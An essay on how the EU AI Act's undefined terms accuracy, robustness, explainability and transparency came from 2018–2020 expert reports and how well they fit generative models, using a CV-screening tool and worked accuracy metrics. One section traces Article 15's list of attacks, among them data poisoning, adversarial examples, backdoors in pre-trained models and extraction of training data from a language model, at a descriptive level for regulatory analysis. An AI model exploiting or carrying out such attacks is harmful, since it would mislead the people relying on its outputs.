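# How fast technical AI safety terms go out of date in EU law

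## The four terms, the layers of EU law, and what counts as out of date

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Much of the vocabulary of those requirements is older than the law. Accuracy, robustness, explainability and transparency were already working terms in EU strategy papers and expert reports between 2018 and 2020, whose writers mostly had single-purpose systems in mind. According to recital 7 of the AI Act, the rules should take into account one of those documents, the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group), a panel that the European Commission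 appointed in 2018.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the 2026 amendment, has since postponed the high-risk requirements, and those for hiring software now apply only from 2 December 2027. Meanwhile, much of the AI in use has come to depend on large generative models, which produce text, images, code or actions and can serve many purposes. This raises the questions of whether terms chosen for the older kind of system still suit these models, and who can change the terms if they don't.

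The four terms have simple everyday meanings. Accuracy is how often a system gets the right answer. Robustness is how well it keeps working when the input or the surroundings differ from what its makers expected. Explainability is how well a person can find out why the system produced a particular result. Transparency is how much the people who buy the system, use it or encounter it can know about what it is and how it works.

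The AI Act doesn't define any of the four terms. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions as adopted in 2024, lists 68 definitions, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation". The nearest to the four terms is "performance", defined as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. The *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU institutions' manual for drafting laws, requires drafters to use words in their ordinary sense and to define a term where precision calls for it. The meaning of an undefined term can therefore change with technical usage, which helps the term stay current but leaves the people who must comply unsure exactly what the law requires of them.

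### One task, two kinds of model

Take a company that receives thousands of job applications a year and wants software to screen them.

A developer could build the tool as a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The developer collects several thousand past applications, each labelled with the recruiters' decision to invite or reject. Training goes through these examples many times, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For a new application, the finished model returns a score, and a cut-off turns that score into a category. If the cut-off for an invitation is 0.6, an application that scores 0.72 is labelled "invite". To test the tool, the developer holds back 1,000 labelled applications from training. If the model agrees with the recruiters on 870 of them, its accuracy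 is 87%. Because the labels are the recruiters' own past decisions, high accuracy means agreement with the recruiters, including their prejudices. If the company later wants the tool to sort applicants by which department suits them, the developer needs new labels and another round of training.

The same tool can also be built on a large generative model, which another company has usually already trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Nobody needs to label this text, because the next word is itself the right answer; engineers call this self-supervision. Further training on examples and ratings of good replies teaches the model to follow instructions. The screening firm then writes instructions to assess how well a CV fits the job description and give reasons. The output is prose, such as a paragraph on the candidate's experience or a ranking of forty applicants with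 a comment on each. The wording can change when a recruiter submits the same CV twice, since these models usually pick each word with some randomness.

Changing a sentence in the instructions can be enough to adapt this version to a new task. Without new training, the same model can draft the rejection letters, translate a CV from Polish and, with access to a calendar, book the interviews.

The two versions can overlap. A screening firm can instruct a generative model to reply only "high fit" or "low fit", and anyone can then count its answers like a classifier's. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked cases from its AI Act help desk, describes nine recruitment tools that count as high-risk. All nine produce similarly limited output, since they score, rank, filter or pick out people, and none writes a free-form assessment of a candidate. The law would still cover a tool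 that did, because the classification depends on what a tool is for and how far it influences the decision, not on the form of its output.

### Systems, models and the companies responsible for them

An AI model is the trained component of an AI system. The system is the whole product, including the page where the recruiter uploads CVs, the standing instructions, the link to the applicant database and any filter on the output. Under Article 3, a system infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A score is a prediction and a written assessment is content, so both versions of the screening tool qualify. A spreadsheet formula that rejects everyone without a driving licence does not, because recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules people wrote. In the same recital, legislators wrote that they wanted a definition flexible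 enough to accommodate rapid technical change.

The AI Act has a separate category for models, the general-purpose AI model, which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large generative model behind the second version of the tool belongs in this category, but the classifier does not because it performs only one task.

A system is high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the help desk's copy of the classification rules, sets out two routes. The first covers a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if existing product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale, as it does for many medical devices. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*, a law firm's note for employers, quotes the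 entry on recruitment, which includes systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

A system on that list can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission says that tools that schedule interviews or file CV data in a searchable database are exempt. A system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data, is never exempt. The Commission also treats a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The screening tool is high-risk in both versions.

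Responsibility then depends on each company's role. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its own work. For the classifier, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The generative version usually involves a third company, the model's developer. That company is the provider of the model, while the screening firm is the provider of the system and bears most of the high-risk duties.

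The intended purpose of a classifier trained on hiring decisions is clear, but it is harder to establish when an employer skips the screening firm and pastes CVs into a general chatbot. The definition of intended purpose refers to the use that the *provider* has in mind, and the chatbot's vendor may have had no particular use in mind. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says the user sets the purpose in such cases, so an employer with a high-risk use may take on a provider's obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place some of the responsibility back on the vendor. If the vendor presents its product as good for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the chatbot itself as high-risk. Excluding hiring in the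 terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's advertising promotes that use.

### Who writes the rules, and which ones bind

A word such as "accuracy" can turn up in several layers of EU rules, and its legal force depends on the layer.

| Layer | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Recital | Parliament and Council, from a Commission proposal | Gives reasons; creates no duties |
| Article | Parliament and Council, from a Commission proposal | Binding |
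| Annex | Parliament and Council, from a Commission proposal | Binding, as part of the act |
| Delegated act | Commission, under a power in the act | Binding |
| Guideline | Commission | Not binding |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, with a legal benefit for those who follow it |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process that the Commission's AI Office organises | Voluntary, without that benefit |

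The articles contain the AI Act's binding rules. The Act is a regulation, so it binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, as the European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Drafters may not put rules in them, but courts use them to work out the purpose of an unclear article. The European Union advises its drafters against amending recitals when an act changes, because recitals record the reasons at the time of adoption. Unless the Act is fully recast, then, recital 12's account of inference should stay as it was in 2024, even if the articles it explains change.

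Annexes hold lists and technical material, and they are often the part of a law that a delegated act changes. The Commission can use a delegated act to change non-essential parts of a law, within limits that the law sets, and Parliament and the Council can object to the act or revoke the power. For example, the Commission could add a new use to the list in Annex III, but it could not change the essential elements of the AI Act.

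Guidelines contain the European Commission's reading of the law, but the Commission acknowledges in its draft that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. If a screening firm's product is among the Commission's exempt examples, that is good evidence, but not a guarantee, of how regulators will treat it.

Harmonised standards can supply the detail that the articles leave out, such as which tests to run on the screening tool and how to report the results. For the AI Act, the Commission has turned to CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies. Providers do not have to follow a standard, but those that do get a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that their product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, contrasts this with the code of practice for general-purpose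 models. The Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance, but following it brings no such presumption.

The layer also determines how a problem can be fixed. If nobody knows how to measure accuracy in a written assessment, a good standard might solve that without any change to the law. But a standard can't add a dangerous use that is missing from Annex III.

### Three ways to go out of date

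The *Joint Practical Guide* for EU drafters treats a provision as obsolete when newer rules have contradicted it or made it redundant, and advises legislators to repeal such provisions expressly. Technical change doesn't itself create a conflicting rule or a repeal, so a provision can remain in force, unchanged, long after it has stopped serving its purpose. This can happen in three ways.

The first is a measurement gap, where the term remains in the law but nobody can measure what it requires in the way the drafters assumed. The classifier's accuracy was 870 out of 1,000. Suppose the generative version describes an applicant as "strong on logistics, thin on leadership". That description has no answer key, and two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether it is right.

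A scope gap, by contrast, arises when a risk, or the party able to deal with it, lies outside what the provision covers. Suppose the large generative model tends to mark down CVs with career breaks. The high-risk duties fall on the screening firm, which can reword its instructions and check the results but often cannot retrain the model. The model's developer could retrain it but is subject to different rules.

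The last kind is outdated detail, where a number, example or method in the text is no longer current. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). If developers learn to reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the arithmetic, some models that legislators meant to cover will fall below the threshold, though the idea behind it could still be sound.

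Each term needs all three tests because it can fail one and pass the others. The number in the computing threshold may become outdated, but developers can still count the operations, and the rule still applies to the company that trained the model. The accuracy requirement has nearly the opposite problem. It contains no figure that could become outdated, but the provider of a generative screening tool is unsure what to count.

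## How the terms passed from expert reports into the AI Act

The four terms took six years to get from a strategy paper into binding law. Most of the documents in between had no legal force, and the experts who set the vocabulary were writing mainly for people who build and use AI, not for legislators.

### From the strategy to the ethics guidelines

The first document is the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (April 2018), a non-binding strategy paper of the type called a communication. It named transparency as an ethical principle and treated explainability mostly as a subject for research. People need to understand how the technology works, it said, so the EU would support work on explainable AI. Accuracy and robustness had no comparable role yet. The examples were single-task tools, such as software that helps emergency services recognise a cardiac arrest from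 the sound of a caller's voice. The German think tank cep objected that the demand for "transparent" AI was too imprecise.

In June 2018 the Commission appointed the Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for practitioners and separate policy recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group from inside the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the 52 members came from a wide range of backgrounds and interest groups, and that their task was to turn abstract principles into steps a developer could follow. The wording that reached the AI Act came largely from the guidelines, even though the recommendations were the ones meant for lawmakers.

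The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. The draft had ten requirements, including robustness and transparency. The group treated accuracy as part of robustness and described it as the ability "to correctly classify information into the correct categories", or to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. It treated explainability as a form of transparency, and also adopted a broader ethical principle called explicability. The group stated that the draft was neither an official Commission document nor legally binding.

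The expert group also wrote that "all current AI is still domain-specific", meaning that each system worked in only one field. Its members could not agree how much to worry about artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of tasks, and asked the public for views. They received more than 500 comments, which Smuha reports were as divided on this point as the group was.

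The group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It had reduced the ten requirements to seven, as shown on the document's official page, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Robustness and safety became a single requirement, "technical robustness and safety", which still included accuracy. Transparency still included explainability, along with traceability and telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Compliance remained voluntary, but the Commission endorsed the seven requirements the same day. Agence Europe (2019), a Brussels news service, reported that the Commission had given itself a year to decide whether regulation was necessary.

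### What the January 2020 report took for granted

The guidelines called on developers to make systems robust and explainable but gave little detail on how an engineer could check either property. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, tried to supply that detail. They reviewed the technical literature and suggested how standards and certification could draw on it. Their report had no legal force, and its opening page states that it does not represent a Commission policy position.

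The report gave the policy terms technical meanings. It linked robustness to known attacks, tests on altered data, and mathematical proofs that a small change in the input cannot change the output. It divided transparency into how a model computes its output, how its makers built it, and whether people can understand why it behaves as it does. It recommended standard methods for testing robustness. It also called for "explainability-by-design", in which developers of systems that could harm people's rights plan for explanations from the start.

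All of this was based on AI as it was used around 2019. The overview described supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produces the CV classifier, as predominant and mainly applied in systems that make decisions. Its example for evaluating performance was a tumour detector that turns a probability into a yes or no at a cut-off. It mentioned self-supervised learning, the method that produces today's large language models, only as another name for unsupervised learning, whose aim it described as grouping examples by similarity.

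The experts knew about generative models. Their examples included a physics group that simulates sensor signals and an advertising system that writes its own slogans. They did not foresee that one generative model would serve as the base for thousands of unrelated products. The statement that "supervised techniques are predominant" was a fair description of the market in 2020, but a weak basis for rules that would apply years later.

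Hamon and colleagues' account of attacks was similarly narrow. They noted that most known attacks targeted image classification. In their main illustration, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that had recognised a school bus now mislabels it with high confidence. Their example of broader testing also used photographs, with artificial snow, fog and blur added. They did mention successful attacks on speech recognition, text summarisation and generative models, but research on image classifiers was the most developed and offered regulators the most developed tests.

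AI researchers reportedly agreed that AI was unlikely to reach human level for some decades, though they no longer agree on this. In 2020, that agreement gave regulators a reason to assess each system against one declared task, because a system that could take on almost any task seemed too far off to plan for.

Despite these assumptions, the report recognised that the field was moving fast and that policies would have to keep up to stay relevant. It noted that a system that keeps learning can behave very differently after a few updates, and raised the question of whether certificates should expire.

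### From the White Paper to the final Act

The new Commission that took office in December 2019 had promised action on AI within its first 100 days. It published its White Paper, *On Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2020. As a consultation document, the White Paper created no obligations, but it was the first in the series to sketch what a law might require. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses only. It made "robustness and accuracy" a joint heading, where accuracy had previously been a component of robustness, and gave explainability no heading of its own. It
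 turned transparency into more concrete tasks, such as keeping records and informing people about a system's capabilities and limits.

In its *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge asked the Commission to interpret robustness as dealing adequately with both errors and attacks. The law the Commission later proposed covered attacks mainly under a separate term, cybersecurity.

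The Expert Group finished its work in July 2020 with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves. The list, which the group had revised after a trial that ran until December 2019, contained questions about all four terms. Under robustness, for instance, the group asked whether developers had considered data poisoning and "model evasion", two kinds of attack that the AI Act later named.

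In its account of the group's work, the European Commission wrote that the seven requirements "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". It confirmed this in the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, where it stated that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Expert Group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had helped to test. The Commission therefore acknowledged the connection for the general vocabulary, so it does not have to be inferred from similar wording.

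The proposal was drafted as law, although it had no binding force until Parliament and the Council adopted it. Article 13 covered transparency and information for users, and Article 15 covered "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". These articles would turn the experts' voluntary recommendations on those subjects into obligations for the providers of particular systems. The experts had also recommended explainability, but no article required it by name.

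The governments in the Council settled their negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The Council kept the basic structure of Article 15. Parliament proposed a new article of general principles for all AI systems, in which explainability was again part of transparency. It also proposed a right for affected people to an explanation of certain decisions. Both added rules for general-purpose AI, which the original proposal had lacked. In the final Act of 2024, accuracy, robustness and transparency are binding requirements, while explainability remains in a recital and, in a different form, as a limited right to an explanation.

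The table traces each term through the documents. A "requirement" is something described as a requirement in a text without legal force, and a "duty" is an obligation in an article of a law or draft law. "Absent" means that the term had neither role, even if the word occurs in the document.

| Document | Accuracy | Robustness | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission strategy, April 2018 | Absent | Absent | Research aim | Principle |
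| Expert Group draft, December 2018 | Part of robustness | Requirement | Principle ("explicability") and part of transparency | Requirement |
| Final guidelines, April 2019 | Part of robustness | Requirement | Principle ("explicability") and part of transparency | Requirement |
| Hamon and colleagues, January 2020 | Measure of performance | Recommended subject of tests and certificates | Recommended design practice | Recommended practice |
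| White Paper, February 2020 | Proposed requirement | Proposed requirement | Absent | Proposed requirement, as records and information |
| Assessment list, July 2020 | Checklist question | Checklist question | Checklist question | Checklist question |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Proposed duty | Proposed duty | Absent from the articles | Proposed duty |
| Council position, December 2022 | Proposed duty | Proposed duty | Absent from the articles | Proposed duty |
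| Parliament position, June 2023 | Proposed duty | Principle and proposed duty | Part of the transparency principle; proposed right to an explanation | Principle and proposed duty |
| AI Act, 2024 | Duty | Duty | Recital; limited right to an explanation | Duty |

### "Model flaws", from a technical report to Article 15

An unusual phrase is easier to trace than a general word such as "robustness", which could have reached the Act by many routes. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and it lists the AI-specific weaknesses that providers must address where appropriate. The last item is "model flaws", a phrase that is not a standard category in computer security and that the Act does not define.

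The January 2020 report by Hamon and colleagues uses the same phrase. It lists three typical vulnerabilities of AI systems: data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed the same three in the same order, in what was then Article 15(4).

| Weak point | JRC report, January 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Data poisoning": deliberately introducing false data during training | "Data poisoning": attacks that try to manipulate the training dataset | As in the proposal |
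| Pre-trained components | Described under data poisoning, without a label | Absent | "Model poisoning" |
| Inputs | "Adversarial examples": inputs deliberately designed to be misclassified | "Adversarial examples": inputs designed to make the model commit a mistake | As in the proposal, with "model evasion" as a second label |
| Confidential data | Treated separately, under data protection | Absent | "Confidentiality attacks", without a definition |
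| The model itself | "Model flaws": exploiting weaknesses in the mathematics of learning | "Model flaws", without a definition | As in the proposal |

The additions in the last column came from Parliament's 2023 position. Two of them cover dangers that the JRC researchers had already described. The researchers had warned that an attacker could hide a backdoor, a secret way of triggering bad behaviour, in a pre-trained model that other companies then reuse. They had also described how outsiders could extract credit card numbers from a language model built to complete text. Neither danger was on their list of three labels or in the Commission's proposal.

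The two lists are probably related, because they share a rare third label and the same order, and they appear in documents from the same institution some fifteen months apart. The shared use of "data poisoning" is almost no evidence on its own, since researchers had used the term for years and the Expert Group had put it in its 2019 guidelines. "Adversarial examples" was just as common.

The proposal and the report by Hamon and colleagues could still be related without one being copied from the other. Hamon and colleagues explain that their report grew out of the cybersecurity chapter of the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so the proposal's drafters may have been working from older JRC material. They also had other sources. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), at Germany's federal office for IT security, discussed poisoning and adversarial attacks as "AI-specific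 vulnerabilities", a term closer to the wording of Article 15 than anything in the JRC's list. Officials also met in the same working groups. The JRC and DG CONNECT, the Commission department that led work on the proposal, were both observers for *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published four months before the proposal.

The three-part list appears to be older than any of these. The first work that Hamon and colleagues cite for it is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Its summary lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and the exploitation of flaws in the design of autonomous systems' goals, in the same order. If the third item began there, its meaning later changed. Brundage and colleagues were concerned with a system that has the wrong goal, while the JRC researchers wrote about weaknesses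 in the mathematics of learning, such as an architecture that random noise easily confuses. The legislators kept only two words for this item and did not explain them.

A provider would have to do different things under each reading. Under the JRC's reading, the firm that sells the CV-screening tool should check whether its type of model has known technical weaknesses. If the phrase comes from the idea of flawed goals, the firm should also check whether an applicant could exploit a tool that aims only to reproduce recruiters' past choices. In ordinary language, a "model flaw" could be almost any defect. Recital 76, which explains the cybersecurity rules, gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples but does not define the term. The phrase may therefore cover attacks on generative models that nobody had in mind in 2020, but providers cannot tell from the text which ones.

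Only internal drafts, notes or testimony from Article 15's drafters could establish where they found the list. The wording also cannot show whether they shared the JRC report's assumptions. One change is evidence against a narrow view of AI. In the JRC report, adversarial inputs cause a model to *misclassify*, whereas in the proposal and the Act they cause it to make a *mistake*, which a system that writes text can also do. *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 OpenAI blog post, had explained adversarial examples in nearly the same words as the Act, so the broader definition was available well before the JRC wrote its own.

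### Why recital 27 keeps the language of 2019

Recital 27 of the AI Act repeats the headings of the Expert Group's seven requirements, from human agency and oversight to accountability. The headings appear there five years after the guidelines, in a law that by then also covered general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such recital.

Recital 27 of the AI Act lists all seven headings from the 2019 guidelines and explains each one except accountability. The reason probably lies in an article of general principles that Parliament proposed. Parliament wanted everyone within the law's scope to make their best efforts to follow six principles, which it took from the guidelines, leaving out accountability. The final Act has no such article, but the explanations in recital 27 are close to Parliament's wording. The simplest reading is that the negotiators moved Parliament's text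 into the recitals and restored the seventh heading from the guidelines. That would have kept a reference to the ethics work that Parliament valued without creating a second set of duties next to Articles 13 and 15.

The Expert Group had called the seven items requirements and derived them from four more abstract principles, but in recital 27 they became "non-binding ethical principles". Accuracy, robustness and transparency also have binding versions elsewhere in the Act, and the two versions do not always match. For example, robustness in the recital includes resilience against people who try to alter a system's use or performance, while Article 15 places that kind of resilience under cybersecurity.

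Nobody has an obvious occasion to update the wording. The Expert Group described its draft as a living document that needed regular updates, but its mandate ended in July 2020 and it produced no later edition. Legislators do not normally amend recitals when they amend a law. A new edition of the guidelines would not change the recital, which refers specifically to the 2019 guidelines.

A court could still use the recital's account of transparency, which includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", to help interpret an unclear article. Under the recital, developers should also apply the principles, when possible, in the design of AI *models*, and those who draft voluntary codes of conduct should build on them. The 2019 vocabulary therefore extends to large generative models, but at this point in the Act only as encouragement.

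## Accuracy: from correct classification to open-ended text

The Expert Group defines accuracy in terms of correct categories, predictions and decisions. This definition works as long as someone can say what the correct answer would have been. The CV classifier's output can be checked against recruiters' past decisions, but there is no comparable set of correct answers for a written assessment.

The group recognised that "accuracy" could cover several measures. In the 2019 trial version of its checklist, reproduced in the online ethics guide *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, it asked developers whether they had assessed "what level and definition of accuracy" their system needed. Five years later, legislators made accuracy compulsory for high-risk systems without specifying the level or the definition.

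### What Article 15 and Annex IV require

*Article 15*, the European Commission help desk's copy of the provision as adopted in 2024, has three paragraphs on accuracy. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently in that respect throughout their lifecycle. The second requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities, the institutes responsible for reliable measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. None of the paragraphs sets a level or names a metric.

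The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a provider's technical documentation to include the metrics, a description of the test data, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Providers must state the system's expected overall accuracy for its intended purpose, and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. They must also explain why the metrics suit the system. A screening firm that claims its tool is "95% accurate" therefore has to show where the figure came from, break it down (by age group, say) and defend the choice of metric.

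The word "appropriate" lets the requirement change with the technology. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Recital 74 ties the required level of accuracy to the state of the art. An error rate that is acceptable in December 2027 might be too high three years later, even if the text stays the same.

"Consistently" is harder to define. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that the Act doesn't explain how to measure consistent performance. Researchers often look at how much a metric varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and there is no agreed limit on how much is acceptable. The problem is worse for a screening tool that runs on another company's model. If that company replaces the model with a new version in June, the accuracy the screening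 firm measured in March may no longer hold.

### The classifier that rejects everyone

A classifier that decides whether to invite an applicant can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can invite a suitable person (a true positive, TP) or reject an unsuitable one (a true negative, TN). It can also invite an unsuitable person (a false positive, FP) or reject a suitable one (a false negative, FN). The three most common metrics combine these counts:

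- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all decisions that are right
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of invited applicants who are suitable
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of suitable applicants who get an invitation

If 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable, a system that rejects everyone gets 950 decisions right. It is 95% accurate, but useless to the employer and unfair to the 50 suitable applicants. A system that invites 90 applicants, 40 of them suitable, gets 940 decisions right, so it is 94% accurate.

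| | Rejects everyone | Invites 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and invited (TP) | 0 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and invited (FP) | 0 | 50 |
| Suitable and rejected (FN) | 50 | 10 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (TN) | 950 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Precision | Undefined (0/0) | 44% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |

The useful system has lower accuracy than the one that rejects everyone. This problem is well known, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* recommends using precision and recall instead when one category is rare. Another option is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct decisions among suitable people and the share among unsuitable people. On this measure, the system that rejects everyone scores 50% and the useful system scores 87%.

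Engineers already knew all this in January 2020, when Hamon and colleagues, researchers at the Commission, wrote their report. They explained that moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, and that it may be hard to say what score is good enough. They wrote that any metric only approximates the real task, so a developer who optimises for it can get a high score with a tool that doesn't solve the problem. They also recommended testing on data from another time and place, and warned against test sets made up of obvious cases.

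Even for classifiers, there are several ways to measure accuracy. But all of these metrics are calculated from the same four counts, which anyone with labelled test data can work out.

### Two hundred written summaries

Suppose the screening firm now uses a large generative model to write a short summary of each CV for the recruiter. To test the model, the firm splits 200 summaries into factual claims, such as "she worked in Rotterdam" or "he has a forklift licence". Each summary contains eight claims, for a total of 1,600. The firm checks them against the CVs and finds that 48 are false.

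The error rate per claim is 48 out of 1,600, or 3%. The share of summaries containing an error depends on how the false claims are distributed. If each false claim is in a different summary, 48 of the 200 summaries contain an error, or 24%. If the false claims are concentrated in as few summaries as possible, only six contain an error, or 3%. If every claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, the expected share of summaries with at least one error is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. The firm could truthfully declare that 97% of claims are correct, but an applicant would probably care more about the chance that their own summary contains an error.

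If each summary made sixteen claims, the same 3% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 39% of summaries. A tool that writes longer summaries can therefore have a larger share of summaries with errors, even if its error rate per claim stays the same.

The number of claims in a text is a matter of judgement. "She led a team of twelve in Rotterdam from 2018 to 2021" could count as one claim or four, so if only the team size is wrong, the sentence is either entirely false or three-quarters true. Errors also differ in seriousness. A wrong start date is a nuisance, but an invented dismissal for theft could get an application rejected.

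The 3% doesn't include omissions. A summary can contain eight true statements and leave out the one qualification the job requires. Measuring omissions takes something like recall, the share of the important facts that the summary includes, and someone has to decide beforehand which facts are important. Two careful recruiters would draw up different lists, and two good summaries of the same CV can differ in nearly every sentence. Summaries can also contain judgements, such as "strong on logistics, thin on leadership", that a CV can't prove or disprove.

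### Substitutes for an answer key

Developers have three main ways of testing open-ended text, and each replaces the missing answer key with something else.

In the simplest factuality tests, the model answers short questions with known answers, and the tester counts the correct ones. In longer tests, the tester breaks a text into claims and compares each with a source, as the screening firm did with the CVs. This works well when there is a definite source, but less well for a chatbot that answers questions about anything. It also does not measure whether the text is relevant, complete or fair.

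Human ratings cover those qualities. Recruiters might score each summary from one to five or pick the better of two, and their opinions then serve as the answer key. If two experienced recruiters reach the same verdict on only 70 of 100 summaries, a tool whose verdicts match one recruiter's on 75 isn't obviously wrong about the other 25.

In model-based grading, a second language model reads the CV and the summary and gives the score. It can check 1,600 claims in minutes, but its own errors affect the result. If the grader caught 90% of false claims and wrongly flagged 2% of true ones, it would flag about 43 of the 48 false claims and about 31 of the 1,552 true ones. The measured error rate would be 4.6% instead of 3%, and more than two in five flags would be mistaken. A provider that relies on such a grader needs people to check a sample of its verdicts, and it should report how often the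 people and the grader disagree.

Another option is to test the generative model on questions that have an answer key. *COMPL-AI* (2024) turned the Act's terms into scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

When a model chooses among four options on a benchmark, it acts as a classifier, so the old formula applies again. This makes models easy to compare, but a good benchmark score doesn't show how many false claims a screening firm's summaries contain. Article 15 also applies to whole systems, including the firm's instructions and filters, so testing the model alone isn't enough.

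*COMPL-AI* is now mostly of historical interest because newer models have come out and benchmarks also go out of date. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or case law explaining what level of accuracy was appropriate. They were unsure whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage. A European standard on accuracy and robustness was still in draft. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to the accuracy requirement and plans to revise it as the standards develop.

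### Four choices behind one percentage

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined how much a provider has to decide before it can declare any accuracy figure. In a legal and technical analysis, they read Article 15 together with the documentation duties and the plans for standards, then worked through the steps of evaluating one high-risk product, software that detects melanoma (a skin cancer) in photographs. They begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system which never detects it could score about as well.

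They identify four choices, and at each one a technical decision contains a judgement about which harms are acceptable.

The provider has to choose metrics. Plain accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. The provider can give the missed cancer more weight, but any weight implies that a patient's death can be traded against a clinic's time at some fixed rate, which some people would reject on principle. In hiring, the provider has to weigh a suitable candidate's lost opportunity against half an hour of a recruiter's time.

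A provider that uses several metrics must decide how to balance them. The F-score, for instance, combines precision and recall into one number, and a setting called beta determines which counts for more. The effect of beta is not proportional, so an auditor who sees only the final score will struggle to tell which one the developer prioritized. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting each metric separately, although the provider then has to set a minimum for each.

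A test set can have the right proportion of women and the right proportion of each ethnic group and still include too few black women to reveal a problem that affects them. Small samples also make results uncertain. In the hiring example, the 80% recall is based on just 50 suitable applicants, so plausible values range from roughly 70% to 90%. Developers commonly estimate such a range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets from the original one and measuring how much the score varies.

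The last choice is the threshold for acceptable accuracy. A requirement to match human performance would have to specify whether that means the average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on how the software is used. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with a lower score.

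The study concludes that no single metric or threshold could work for all high-risk uses. It also concludes that the coming standards will probably regulate procedure and leave the hard judgements to providers and ultimately to the authorities. The danger is that providers settle for superficial tests. This seems to me a correct reading of the text, but it rests on an argument from one example, without data on how providers actually choose their tests.

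They also chose melanoma partly because labelled photographs simplify the analysis, and they expect the same choices to be harder in many other tasks. Summarising a CV is one such task.

### False statements about people

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a separate accuracy principle, which requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. It concerns what an organisation records or states about a particular person, whereas the AI Act's requirement concerns how well a system performs overall.

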